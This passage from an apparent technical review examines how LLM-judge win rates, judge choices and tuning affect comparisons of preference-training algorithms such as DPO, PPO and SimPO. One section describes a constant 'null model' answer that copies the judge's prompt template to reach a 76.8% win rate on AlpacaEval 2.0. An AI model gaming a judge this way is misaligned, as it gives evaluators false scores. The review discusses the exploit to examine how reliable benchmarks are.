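Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $z_m^{(i)}$ and $z_b^{(i)}$ are the two answers to it, and $f$ is the judge's verdict, which can be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, or a probability in between. These two kinds of verdict can produce different win rates. If the judge gives the model a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, averaging the probabilities yields a win rate of 60%, while counting the more likely winner yields 100%.

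Evaluators must also choose how to count ties. If a model has 10 strong wins, 20 slight wins, 30 ties and 40 slight losses on 100 prompts, its win rate is 30% over all prompts, 43% if ties are dropped, and 45% if each tie counts as half a win. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), Arena-Hard counts a strong preference as three wins, a slight one as one and a tie as half. Under that rule, the model gets 65 wins out of a weighted total of 120, or 54%, which puts it ahead on the same verdicts.

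A model's answers depend on decoding settings, which control how randomly it picks each token. For AlpacaEval, *RainbowPO* (2024) gives a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.1, while *InSPO* (2025) gives the same temperature and a top-p of 0.95. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach that value. At 0.1, the model must pick the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 10%, which leaves almost no randomness. At 0.95, it can choose among many tokens.

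### What AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench fix

Public benchmarks remove some of this variation. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, list the original set-up of the most common ones.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Default judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Probability, with a correction for length |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | GPT-4 Turbo | Five levels, both answer orders |
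| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | o3-mini; Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 in the code, Gemini 2.5 on the official leaderboard | Five levels, with a correction for length and formatting |
| MT-Bench | 80 conversations | None for the usual score | GPT-4 | Grade from 1 to 10 |

Two teams can follow Arena-Hard v2.0 but use different judges. MT-Bench's usual score is an average grade, so it can't be converted into a win rate.

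Win rates on the same benchmark may also be measured against different opponents. *NILE* (2024) explains that the first version of AlpacaEval used OpenAI's Davinci-003 as the opponent, and the second replaced it with the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo. Zephyr's 90.6% on the first version is therefore a poor guide to how it would score on the second. *InSPO* describes its evaluation as AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but names text-davinci-003 as the opponent. If that is accurate, its scores can't be compared with other AlpacaEval 2 results. The description may equally be a mistake, and a reader could find out only by checking the evaluation files.

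### The same model against another opponent

Under the Elo formula, a model's win rate depends on the strength of its opponent. Suppose a new loss makes a model 50 Elo points stronger. Its win rate rises from 50% to 57.1% against an opponent equal to the original model, but only from 9.1% to 11.8% against an opponent 400 Elo points stronger than the original. Papers using these two opponents would report gains of 7.1 and 2.7 percentage points for the same improvement, so comparing gains instead of win rates doesn't solve the problem.

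A win rate against one opponent can be converted only approximately into a win rate against another. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo judge 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's own answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, because its 50% win rate against GPT-4o implies that the two are equally strong. Xu and colleagues also ranked the models using each of the 20 in turn as the opponent. On average, two of these rankings put only 61% of the models in the same position.

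Lushtaku and colleagues kept the judge (Gemma 4 31B) and its scoring instructions the same across benchmarks, which leaves the prompts and the opponents to explain most of the differences between columns:

| Win rate, % | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0 | MT-Bench, against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78 | 81 | 50 | 85 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 54 | 53 | 15 | 71 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 44 | 51 | 13 | 63 |
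| SmolLM3-3B | 28 | 24 | 4 | 37 |
| Apertus-8B | 9 | 13 | 2 | 17 |

Olmo-3-7B's scores range from 13% to 63%. On Arena-Hard v2.0, the weaker models also cluster near zero, where a real difference between two training methods would be hard to see.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested 22 models as the fixed opponent on Arena-Hard v2.0, with five judges. They compared each resulting ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 for identical orders. Depending on the judge, tau differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst opponents. It differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judges when every model played every other, so the choice of opponent mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. Very strong opponents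 produced poor rankings. OpenAI's o3, for example, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts could not be used to rank the others.

They advise comparing a model trained with a new method directly with the model it is meant to improve on, rather than with an outside model. For a DPO variant, that would be a tuned DPO model trained from the same starting point.

### Length bias and its correction

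LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, so a simple instruction about length can change a model's score. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues showed this by asking models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of the time against its own standard answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for detail. Claude 2.1's win rate rose from 15.7% to 24.4% when it was asked for more detail.

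Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b \;+\; \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{s} \;+\; (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first term is the general difference in quality between the two models. In the second, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the judge. Because tanh flattens out, each further increase in length brings a smaller gain. The third term accounts for the difficulty of the prompt, $\gamma_x$. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions gives the length-controlled win rate.

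For example, suppose the first and third terms add up to −0.5, $\phi$ is 1, and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The length term is then 0.76, and the predicted chance of winning is 56.5%. Removing the length term lowers that chance to 37.8%.

On AlpacaEval, the length correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6% and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Some sensitivity to length remained: an older GPT-4 still scored 21.6% with concise answers and 33.8% with verbose ones. The correction also adjusts for length whether it comes from padding or useful detail, so it may remove part of a real improvement.

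Correcting for length matters particularly for preference training. The models that fell furthest in the ranking after the correction were open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's bias towards longer answers. Raw and corrected win rates also differ widely for some models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places, so comparing one paper's raw win rate with another's corrected one is meaningless.

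### Answer order and preference for own output

A judge may also favour an answer because it comes first or second. Xu and colleagues tested this by comparing models in groups of three and showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the order changed at least one of the three preferences on more than 96% of prompts. GPT-4 Turbo was much more consistent, and averaging its verdicts over both orders, instead of picking one order at random, reduced circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) by 17% to 44%. Averaging did not help GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose averaged verdicts were mostly close to a tie. Both judges are old, but papers still have to report the order they used. Even the JudgeArena results in the table above come from a single order.

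Lushtaku and colleagues add that judges, both open and closed models, prefer their own outputs, though they do not quantify the effect. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo is both judge and opponent, so such a preference would lower every other model's win rate. If it lowered them all equally, the ranking would not change, but a model trained on GPT-4's judgements, as Zephyr was, might have learned some of the judge's preferences, and its win rate would then fall less than those of other models.

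### A high score for a constant answer

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the prompt. One of these texts answered none of the questions but reached a length-controlled win rate of 76.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

The text imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions, including the line that announces the models' outputs. Fixed texts that only tried to persuade the judge of their quality scored at most 0.2%. The attack therefore depended on knowing the judge's template, and an ordinary DPO model is unlikely to produce such text by chance. But the result shows that correcting for length does not protect against other weaknesses, and that evaluators also need to read the answers behind a high win rate. This matters most when online training uses the benchmark's judge as its source of reward, because such training can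 over-optimise for the judge.

### Changing the judge or its instructions

Yorke measured how much the judge's instructions affect the score by varying only those instructions. She had GPT-4.1 judge GPT-4.1 mini's and o3-mini's answers to the 500 hard prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0 under eight sets of instructions. Her score runs from 0 to 100, where 50 means the two models are tied.

| Change from the default | Change in score | Prompts with a different outcome |
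|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | About 1 point | 21.2% |
| Describe the task as coding assistance | +0.47 | 23.3% |
| Put accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% |
| Return only a verdict, without reasoning | −4.09 | 41.6% |

Asking the judge for only its verdict, without its reasoning, lowered the score from 53.45 to 49.36, which moved GPT-4.1 mini from slightly ahead to roughly level. The judge seldom reversed its verdict, but ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts. The verdict-only version also dropped several other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

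In separate runs, replacing GPT-4.1 as the judge with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the score by 0.18 points, and replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered it by 3.97. Each replacement changed the outcome on more than a third of prompts. The score can stay stable despite so many different verdicts because changes in opposite directions cancel in the average. Changes that cancel are harmless when comparing two models, but not when a team uses the individual verdicts as preference pairs for training. Yorke deliberately chose two closely matched models, so the share of changed outcomes would probably be lower for a pair with a clear winner.

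Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found a similar pattern outside pairwise comparison. Ten newer models judged whether answers to difficult questions matched the known solution, and were right 96.5% of the time on average. But the share of errors in which a model accepted a wrong answer varied by up to 56.1 percentage points between models. In a second task, which was to rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, changing the numerical scale shifted the average deviation from human ratings by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. There are no agreed standards for any of these choices. They also cite a recent analysis in which fewer than 8% of language-processing studies with an LLM judge had checked the judge against human judgments.

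### What JudgeArena standardises

JudgeArena, released in August 2026, runs AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and a multilingual version of Arena-Hard through one program. By default, the judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, and the program turns the difference into a probability:

$$P(\text{B preferred to A}) = \sigma\big(0.3\,(s_B - s_A)\big)$$

Scores of 8 and 6 give the better answer a 64.6% chance of winning. Each run saves its full settings, the software versions and a hash of the judge's instructions, which makes even a one-word change detectable.

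JudgeArena's default judge has open weights, which removes the risk that a company alters or withdraws it. Users can still choose any judge, though, and Lushtaku and colleagues acknowledge that someone could tune the configuration until a favoured method looks good. JudgeArena's scores aren't comparable with the benchmarks' published leaderboards, and probably not between its own versions either.

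Lushtaku and colleagues tested the judges against human votes on answers from 20 strong models. With the default instructions, seven judges had a Cohen's kappa between 0.11 and 0.17. If the two options are equally common, a kappa of 0.17 means agreement on 58.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. People don't agree much on these pairs either. When the researchers re-annotated 200 of them by hand, their own kappa was 0.2. That is higher than any judge's, although the researchers describe the judges as doing better.

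The wording of the instructions made little difference in these tests. Gemini 3.1 Flash had a kappa of 0.17 with JudgeArena's instructions and 0.16 with Arena-Hard's. Translating the instructions into Arabic, Polish, Ukrainian or Chinese changed win rates on prompts in those languages by at most 2 points. Lushtaku and colleagues did not measure how much a win rate changes with a different judge, so the best evidence on that comes from Yorke and covers only one pair of models.

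### Why rankings can agree when scores do not

In JudgeArena's results, all four benchmarks ranked the five models above in the same order, even though their scores differed greatly. Mahadik and colleagues likewise found that chat benchmarks mostly ranked DPO settings similarly. Two judges can produce the same ranking even if one gives much higher scores than the other.

An invented example shows why this doesn't help across papers:

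| Model | Win rate with judge 1 | Win rate with judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 35% |
| Q | 30% | 43% |
| R | 40% | 52% |

Both judges rank R above Q. But if one paper tests R with judge 1 and another tests Q with judge 2, readers see win rates of 40% for R and 43% for Q and wrongly conclude that Q is better.

Agreement on rankings also weakens when the models are close in quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that win rates from LLM judges closely followed those from people, but its nine models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. For the 20 strong models in JudgeArena's test, the rank correlation with human votes was only 0.67 to 0.78, with very wide margins of error. When Yorke ran an identical set-up three times, GPT-4.1 mini placed 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28, because several neighbouring models were within about two points of one another.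 A paper that compares DPO with a variant usually trains both from the same SFT model, so the two resulting models are closer in quality than GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B. A correlation of 0.98 across a whole leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell which of the two is better.

### Which outcomes papers measure

Early work on RLHF and DPO, such as that of Rafailov and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, often tested models on summarisation. Some recent papers on preference training use different tests. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and *InSPO* adds MT-Bench. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses all three, plus the mathematics problem sets GSM8K and MATH500.

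None of these three papers lists a dedicated test of refusal, honesty or compliance with harmful requests. Three papers are too few to show how common this omission is, and there are partial exceptions, such as the truthfulness benchmark that Mahadik and colleagues included. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* gives safety as an example of what MT-Bench covers, but the benchmark's eight categories are writing, roleplay, reasoning, mathematics, coding, extraction, science and the humanities.

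Chat benchmarks are a poor substitute for safety tests. Arena-Hard's standard instructions tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity, errors and missing information, but do not mention harm, and its hard prompts are mostly about code and mathematics. A DPO variant could therefore gain several points on Arena-Hard while becoming more likely to answer dangerous requests.

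## What happens to algorithm rankings when the rest of the recipe is held fixed?

Win rates from different papers can't be compared, so evidence about which algorithm is better has to come from studies that train several algorithms on the same models and data and score them the same way. Five such studies, published between February 2024 and March 2026, seem to contradict one another. PPO does worse than simpler methods in one study and better than DPO in two others, while a DPO variant ranks last on a small model and first on a larger one.

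### Simpler algorithms against PPO

In early 2024 PPO was the standard algorithm for RLHF. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models do not need most of its components. PPO treats every token as a separate decision and trains a value model to score unfinished answers. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, can treat the whole answer as one decision. It subtracts a baseline from the answer's reward and makes the answer more or less likely in proportion to the result.

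A version called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $k$ answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline:

$$A_i = R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R(x,y_j)$$

Here $R$ is the penalised reward, and $A_i$ sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of answer $i$. If four answers earn rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1, $A_i$ is 1.33 for the best answer, −1.33 for the worst and 0 for the other two.

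Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia 6.9B on Reddit summaries and on dialogue from HH-RLHF, and trained the original Llama 7B on the dialogue only. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with reference summaries, and their dialogue responses with the dataset's preferred answers.

| Win rate, % | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
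| REINFORCE, running average as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO beat PPO by 10 to 32 points. DPO also beat PPO on dialogue, by 10 points with Pythia and 30 with Llama.

The Llama result may reflect a poor PPO run more than the algorithm itself. PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO, and the judge chose whichever answer was more helpful. Ahmadian and colleagues also tried only two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO. They used 0.000001 for every method, which was the lowest rate in both searches.

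Another setting, λ (lambda), determines how much PPO's advantage relies on the value model's predictions rather than the reward the answer finally received. At λ = 1, it uses the full reward. In a separate experiment, PPO earned more reward the closer λ was to 1. A version with λ = 1 and no clipping won 52.3% of the Llama comparisons, 20 points more than PPO. Clipping made little difference to learning, so λ may explain much of that gap. Readers cannot check this because the paper's training details do not give the λ used in the PPO runs.

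### PPO after more tuning

Two months later, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reported that PPO beat DPO in all their experiments. (This is a different group from the Xu and colleagues who studied LLM judges.) Their programming results show how much the outcome depended on their PPO setup. They trained Code Llama 34B on APPS, a collection of programming problems with automatic tests, and measured the share of introductory problems it solved within five attempts.

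| Training | Problems solved, % |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6 |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0 |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1 |
| + larger batches | 42.3 |
| + reference policy that slowly follows the trained model | 44.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 |

In iterative DPO, the model generates new answers, a reward model or a set of tests labels them, and training repeats. Basic PPO was 16 points worse than iterative DPO, but PPO with all three changes was 10 points better. The last change also alters what the KL penalty measures, because the reference policy is no longer frozen.

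On CodeContest, a harder set of programming problems, PPO solved 22.4% and the SFT model 15.2%. Iterative DPO solved 3.2%, and standard DPO solved none because the model wrote meaningless code.

The gap in dialogue was much smaller. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the models on 100 prompts. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer on 42 and DPO's on 30, with ties on the rest. A split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five if the two models were equally good. Human judges preferred PPO to DPO by 45 to 29, and to iterative DPO by 38 to 33.

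Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for DPO's failures. In their example, the reference policy gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never gives answer C. The dataset contains one pair, in which A is preferred to B. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of B's probability to A's, so it reaches its minimum whenever B's probability is zero, even if A has 0.1 and C has 0.9. PPO cannot reach this result, because the KL penalty is infinite for a policy that gives an answer the reference policy never gives. Real language models give almost every answer some probability, and training may never come near such a minimum, so the example shows that this failure is possible but not that it is likely.

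A further experiment supports the concern that DPO performs worse when its pairs look unlike the model's own answers. On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time when it started from a general SFT model. Further SFT on the dataset's safe answers raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe, and then those in which both were safe, raised it to 95.8%, though the last step made the model much less helpful. PPO reached 99.5% from the general SFT model. A paper could therefore report a safety rate of 55% or 96% for DPO with the same loss, depending on the starting model and which pairs were kept.

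Xu and colleagues did not tune DPO and PPO equally. For DPO, they kept the learning rate at 0.000001 and searched over batch sizes. They separately tested three β values on HH-RLHF and found little difference, but they did not vary the learning rate in that test. Mahadik and colleagues later found that the combination of β and learning rate can matter more than whether DPO is used at all. For PPO, Xu and colleagues added three techniques and chose the best checkpoint on validation data. Better DPO settings might have narrowed the gap on programming, although they would have had to overcome DPO's complete failure on CodeContest.

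### How the algorithm compares with the data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the effect of changing the algorithm with the effects of changing other parts of the recipe. They started from Tülu 2 13B and scored the resulting models on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, code, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The SFT model averaged 56.8.

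The first experiments used DPO on 14 preference datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately. Average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The lowest came from training on 2024 Chatbot Arena votes, which cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The highest came from the version of UltraFeedback that averages separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty into one score. Dataset size was a poor guide to quality, since 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer did about as well as 158,530 from HH-RLHF.

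Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on five datasets, using at most 60,908 preference pairs from each. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. PPO had the higher average score on all five, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean difference of 0.7.

Small changes to the data affected scores about as much as the choice of algorithm did. Replacing UltraFeedback's overall rating with the average of its separate ratings raised DPO's score from 60.3 to 61.0, the same gain as switching from DPO to PPO. Cutting the StackExchange dataset from 500,000 pairs to 60,908 lowered DPO's score from 57.8 to 56.7. If a paper gave only the dataset's name, readers could not tell which version was used.

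The mean of 0.7 also combines gains and losses. PPO beat DPO on code (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but did worse on truthfulness (by 2.5). On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, PPO led by 3.4 points. The result would therefore have been nearly five times the average gain if only chat had been tested, and DPO would have ranked first if only truthfulness had been.

Improving the reward model mattered less than expected. Increasing its size from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's score on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 53.0 to 58.0, but raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on more varied data raised its benchmark score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the overall average of the model trained with it fell by 0.6. Prompts chosen for mathematics improved mathematics performance but had little or no effect on the overall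 average.

Ivison and colleagues therefore rank preference data as the strongest influence, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts. Data ranks first partly because the comparison included weak datasets that a team would be unlikely to choose. But UltraFeedback still beat the next-best dataset, Nectar, by 1.8 points, more than twice PPO's average lead.

### Seventeen algorithms with equal searches

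Unequal tuning weakens the first two studies. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, addressed this by tuning three settings for every algorithm, trying three values of each. Two settings, the learning rate and the weight of the KL term, were tuned for all algorithms. The third was specific to the algorithm, such as the number of answers per prompt in GRPO. The study started from 2-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma and took more than 3,500 training runs.

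The algorithms had three tasks: summarising Reddit posts with a learned reward model, summarising them with a rule-based reward, and dialogue from HH-RLHF. A 7B model then compared the answers of most interest with the SFT model's.

| Win rate against SFT, % | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| DPO (online) | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
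| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

Spangher and colleagues call the first five, with REINFORCE in either form, consistently the best. IPO is a DPO variant with a squared loss, and best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several sampled answers. "Consistently" overstates how well these two did, because on dialogue IPO barely beat the SFT model and best-of-N cloning scored slightly below PPO. The judge was also right only about 70% of the time.

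What this study calls "DPO" collects new preferences during training, unlike the usual offline method. Its β must also differ from the one in the standard formula, because the best DPO settings for both summarisation tasks include a β of zero. The paper describes β as a weight for staying close to the SFT model. In the standard formula, a β of zero would fix the loss at 0.693 whatever the model did, so anyone who copied the published value into an ordinary DPO program would end up with the model they started with.

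Other details are also unclear. The number of algorithms is sixteen in the introduction and seventeen in the abstract, and the full table of win rates has eighteen rows. Three settings with three values each give 27 combinations, or 1,377 runs for 17 algorithms on three tasks, well short of 3,500. Some of the best learning rates are 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is not among the three values listed. The run count and these learning rates suggest further searches that the paper does not describe.

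Giving each algorithm the same number of tuning attempts did not guarantee that each was tuned equally well. For PPO, the search varied only the learning rate, the KL weight and the sampling temperature. It left out batch size and advantage normalisation, and changes to these two took PPO from far below the SFT model to above it in Xu and colleagues' programming tests.

### Twenty DPO losses and four model sizes

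All these studies leave open whether a ranking found on one model holds for a larger one. Li (2026) tested this in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* with OXRL, a program in which 51 algorithms share the code for loading models, preparing data, training and evaluation. Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes on GSM8K problems, in about 240 runs. The main comparison covers eight algorithms, though the three online ones ran only at the two smaller sizes.

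The table gives the share of GSM8K test problems answered correctly by models trained with six of the eight algorithms. SGRPO is a version of GRPO, and KTO is a DPO variant that can learn from unpaired answers marked good or bad.

| GSM8K, % | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
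| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO came last among the 1.5B models, 19.3 points behind first-place SGRPO, but first among the 7B models, where SFT came last. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best and worst of five 1.5B models differed by only 0.54 points, and SGRPO dropped to fourth. On three tests of science and common sense, the difference was 0.47 points. Li concludes that the algorithm matters mainly on the kind of task used for training.

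Li then compared standard DPO with 19 alternative losses at 1.5B parameters, using five seeds for each. DPO averaged 49.8%. Eleven alternatives scored higher, led by ORPO at 53.9%, but none was significantly better after correcting for 19 comparisons. With five seeds, the test can miss a real gain of four points, so the result does not establish that the losses are equally good. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

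The SFT term in ORPO's loss could also explain its position without any effect from preferences, since SFT was the best offline method at this size, with 54.4%. SFT learned here from the dataset's correct solutions, whereas the preference pairs came from the model's own attempts, so SFT and DPO differ in their data as well as their loss.

Li sees a parallel with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images by training one network to fool another. Researchers proposed many variants of the GAN loss, but Li recounts that *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic et al., 2018) found that most did no better than the original under controlled conditions. This precedent is a good reason to distrust a long list of claimed improvements, but it does not settle whether the DPO variants improve on DPO, especially as Li did not tune them.

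### Does SimPO really go from last to first?

SimPO's reversal is the most surprising OXRL result, and it depends heavily on two choices, its settings and the rule for extracting answers.

Li chose not to tune the 20 losses and describes the settings as each method's published defaults. But DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO all have the same learning rate and a β of 0.1, even though SimPO needs a much larger β than DPO because it averages log-probabilities over tokens. Fan and colleagues ran SimPO with β values of 2 and 10.

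SimPO requires a gap of γ/β between the average token log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. With Li's margin γ of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, the gap is 5, so the preferred answer's tokens would have to be about 148 times as likely on average as the rejected answer's. With a β of 2 and a γ of 1, one of Fan and colleagues' combinations, the gap is 0.5, or a factor of 1.65.

The low β in Li's settings also makes correctly and wrongly ranked pairs count almost equally in training. With a gap of 1 per token, a correctly ranked pair gets 60% of the maximum weight and a wrongly ranked pair gets 65%. Under Fan and colleagues' combination, the figures are 27% and 95%.

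SimPO's last place at 1.5B is therefore evidence against this setting rather than against SimPO. The same applies to the only significant difference among the 20 losses. Li argues that tuning would be unlikely to change the overall conclusion because no variant significantly outperformed DPO. But a poor setting can hide a good method, so the failure of untuned losses to beat DPO is weak evidence that tuned ones would fail too.

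The first place at 7B depends on how the evaluation reads an answer. The main results use a strict rule that requires the answer in a set format. Li also reports a flexible rule that looks for the number elsewhere in the text:

| 7B models, GSM8K, % | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

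Under the flexible rule, SimPO is fourth of five and DPO is first. Li takes SimPO's higher strict score as a sign of good formatting. But an answer that satisfies the strict rule should normally satisfy the flexible one too, so the flexible rule may have picked up a wrong number the model wrote after its solution. If so, neither score cleanly measures mathematical ability. At 1.5B the two rules give similar scores, so format does not explain SimPO's poor result there.

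Format also makes the 3B results a weak test of what LoRA does at 7B. Li trained the 7B models with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, but trained all the parameters of the smaller models. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li ran SFT, DPO and SimPO both ways at 3B and found little difference. But before training, the 3B model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one, so the strict scores at 3B mostly reflect whether the model used the right format.

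The 7B models may also have had more training than the 3B models. SFT took about 12 minutes at 3B and 330 minutes at 7B, although the 7B model is little more than twice as large. LoRA does not explain the increase, because the 3B runs with LoRA also took 12 to 13 minutes. If the 7B models did have more training, model size was not the only difference between the runs.

Li summarises the study as a hierarchy in which model size accounts for about 50 points, the difference between online and offline training about 9, and the loss about 1. Most of the 50 points were there before this training, since the smallest and largest untrained models already differ by 56. The figure for the loss is too low even without SimPO. DPO, IPO and KTO were 1.2 points apart at 1.5B in the original runs, but 3.2 apart after Li corrected a fault in the seeds, and 3.6 apart at 7B. All of these results come from one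 model family and one training task, so they may not hold for human preferences about open-ended answers.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Search for settings | Came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Starting model and prompts in each of three set-ups | Algorithm | Two or three learning rates for the online methods | RLOO; DPO above PPO on dialogue |
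| Xu and colleagues | Model family and task | Algorithm, PPO techniques, DPO's starting model and pairs | Mostly for PPO; batch size for DPO | PPO with all its added techniques |
| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2 13B, 11 benchmarks | Dataset, then algorithm, reward model and prompts | Includes PPO's KL weight | UltraFeedback among datasets; PPO over DPO by 0.7 |
| Spangher and colleagues | 2B Gemma models, reward for each task | 17 algorithms | Three values of three settings for each | GRPO, REINFORCE, online DPO, IPO, best-of-N cloning |
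| Li | Qwen 2.5, GSM8K problems, shared code | Algorithm, model size, 20 DPO losses | None for the 20 losses | SGRPO at 1.5B, SimPO at 7B; no loss significantly better than DPO |

The first two rows contradict each other most sharply. Both teams trained 7B Llama models on HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the results with the dataset's preferred answers, using almost the same question. If each tie counts as half a win, Xu and colleagues' results give win rates of 65.5% for DPO and 67.5% for PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues got 61.9% for DPO and 32.0% for PPO. The DPO results are similar, but the PPO results differ by about 35 points.

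The two studies' PPO runs differed substantially. Xu and colleagues set λ to 1, normalised the advantages, used a learning rate ten times as high for the model, and started from Llama 2 instead of the first Llama. Any of these differences could have contributed, and neither study shows which mattered most. The results suggest that PPO can match or slightly exceed DPO on this dataset but is easier to set up badly.

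Spangher and colleagues' ranking of DPO above PPO fits this reading, but they tested online DPO, a stronger method than the offline one that most papers call DPO. Online DPO learns from the model's own answers, as PPO does, so the result provides little evidence about the offline method. Xu and colleagues likewise found that iterative DPO came closer to PPO than standard DPO did on HH-RLHF.

PPO's lead also varies with the task. It was largest in programming, where automatic tests gave PPO an exact reward, and small in dialogue and across Ivison and colleagues' broad set of benchmarks. Passing a program's tests is much closer to the actual goal than scoring well on a learned reward model, which makes mistakes that PPO can exploit. The programming results are therefore a poor guide to training on human preferences.

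In most of the comparisons, the best online method beats offline DPO. RLOO wins by 2 to 11 points in Ahmadian and colleagues' three set-ups, PPO wins in the studies by Xu and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues, and SGRPO wins by 8.9 points in Li's 1.5B runs. The exception is Li's 0.5B model, where DPO was 1.5 points ahead. But online training takes more compute. At 1.5B, one SGRPO run took 2.8 GPU-hours and one DPO run took 0.33, so the same compute would cover eight DPO runs with different settings. Li tried only one DPO setting in that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 8.9-point gap DPO would close with a settings search that used as much compute as the SGRPO run.

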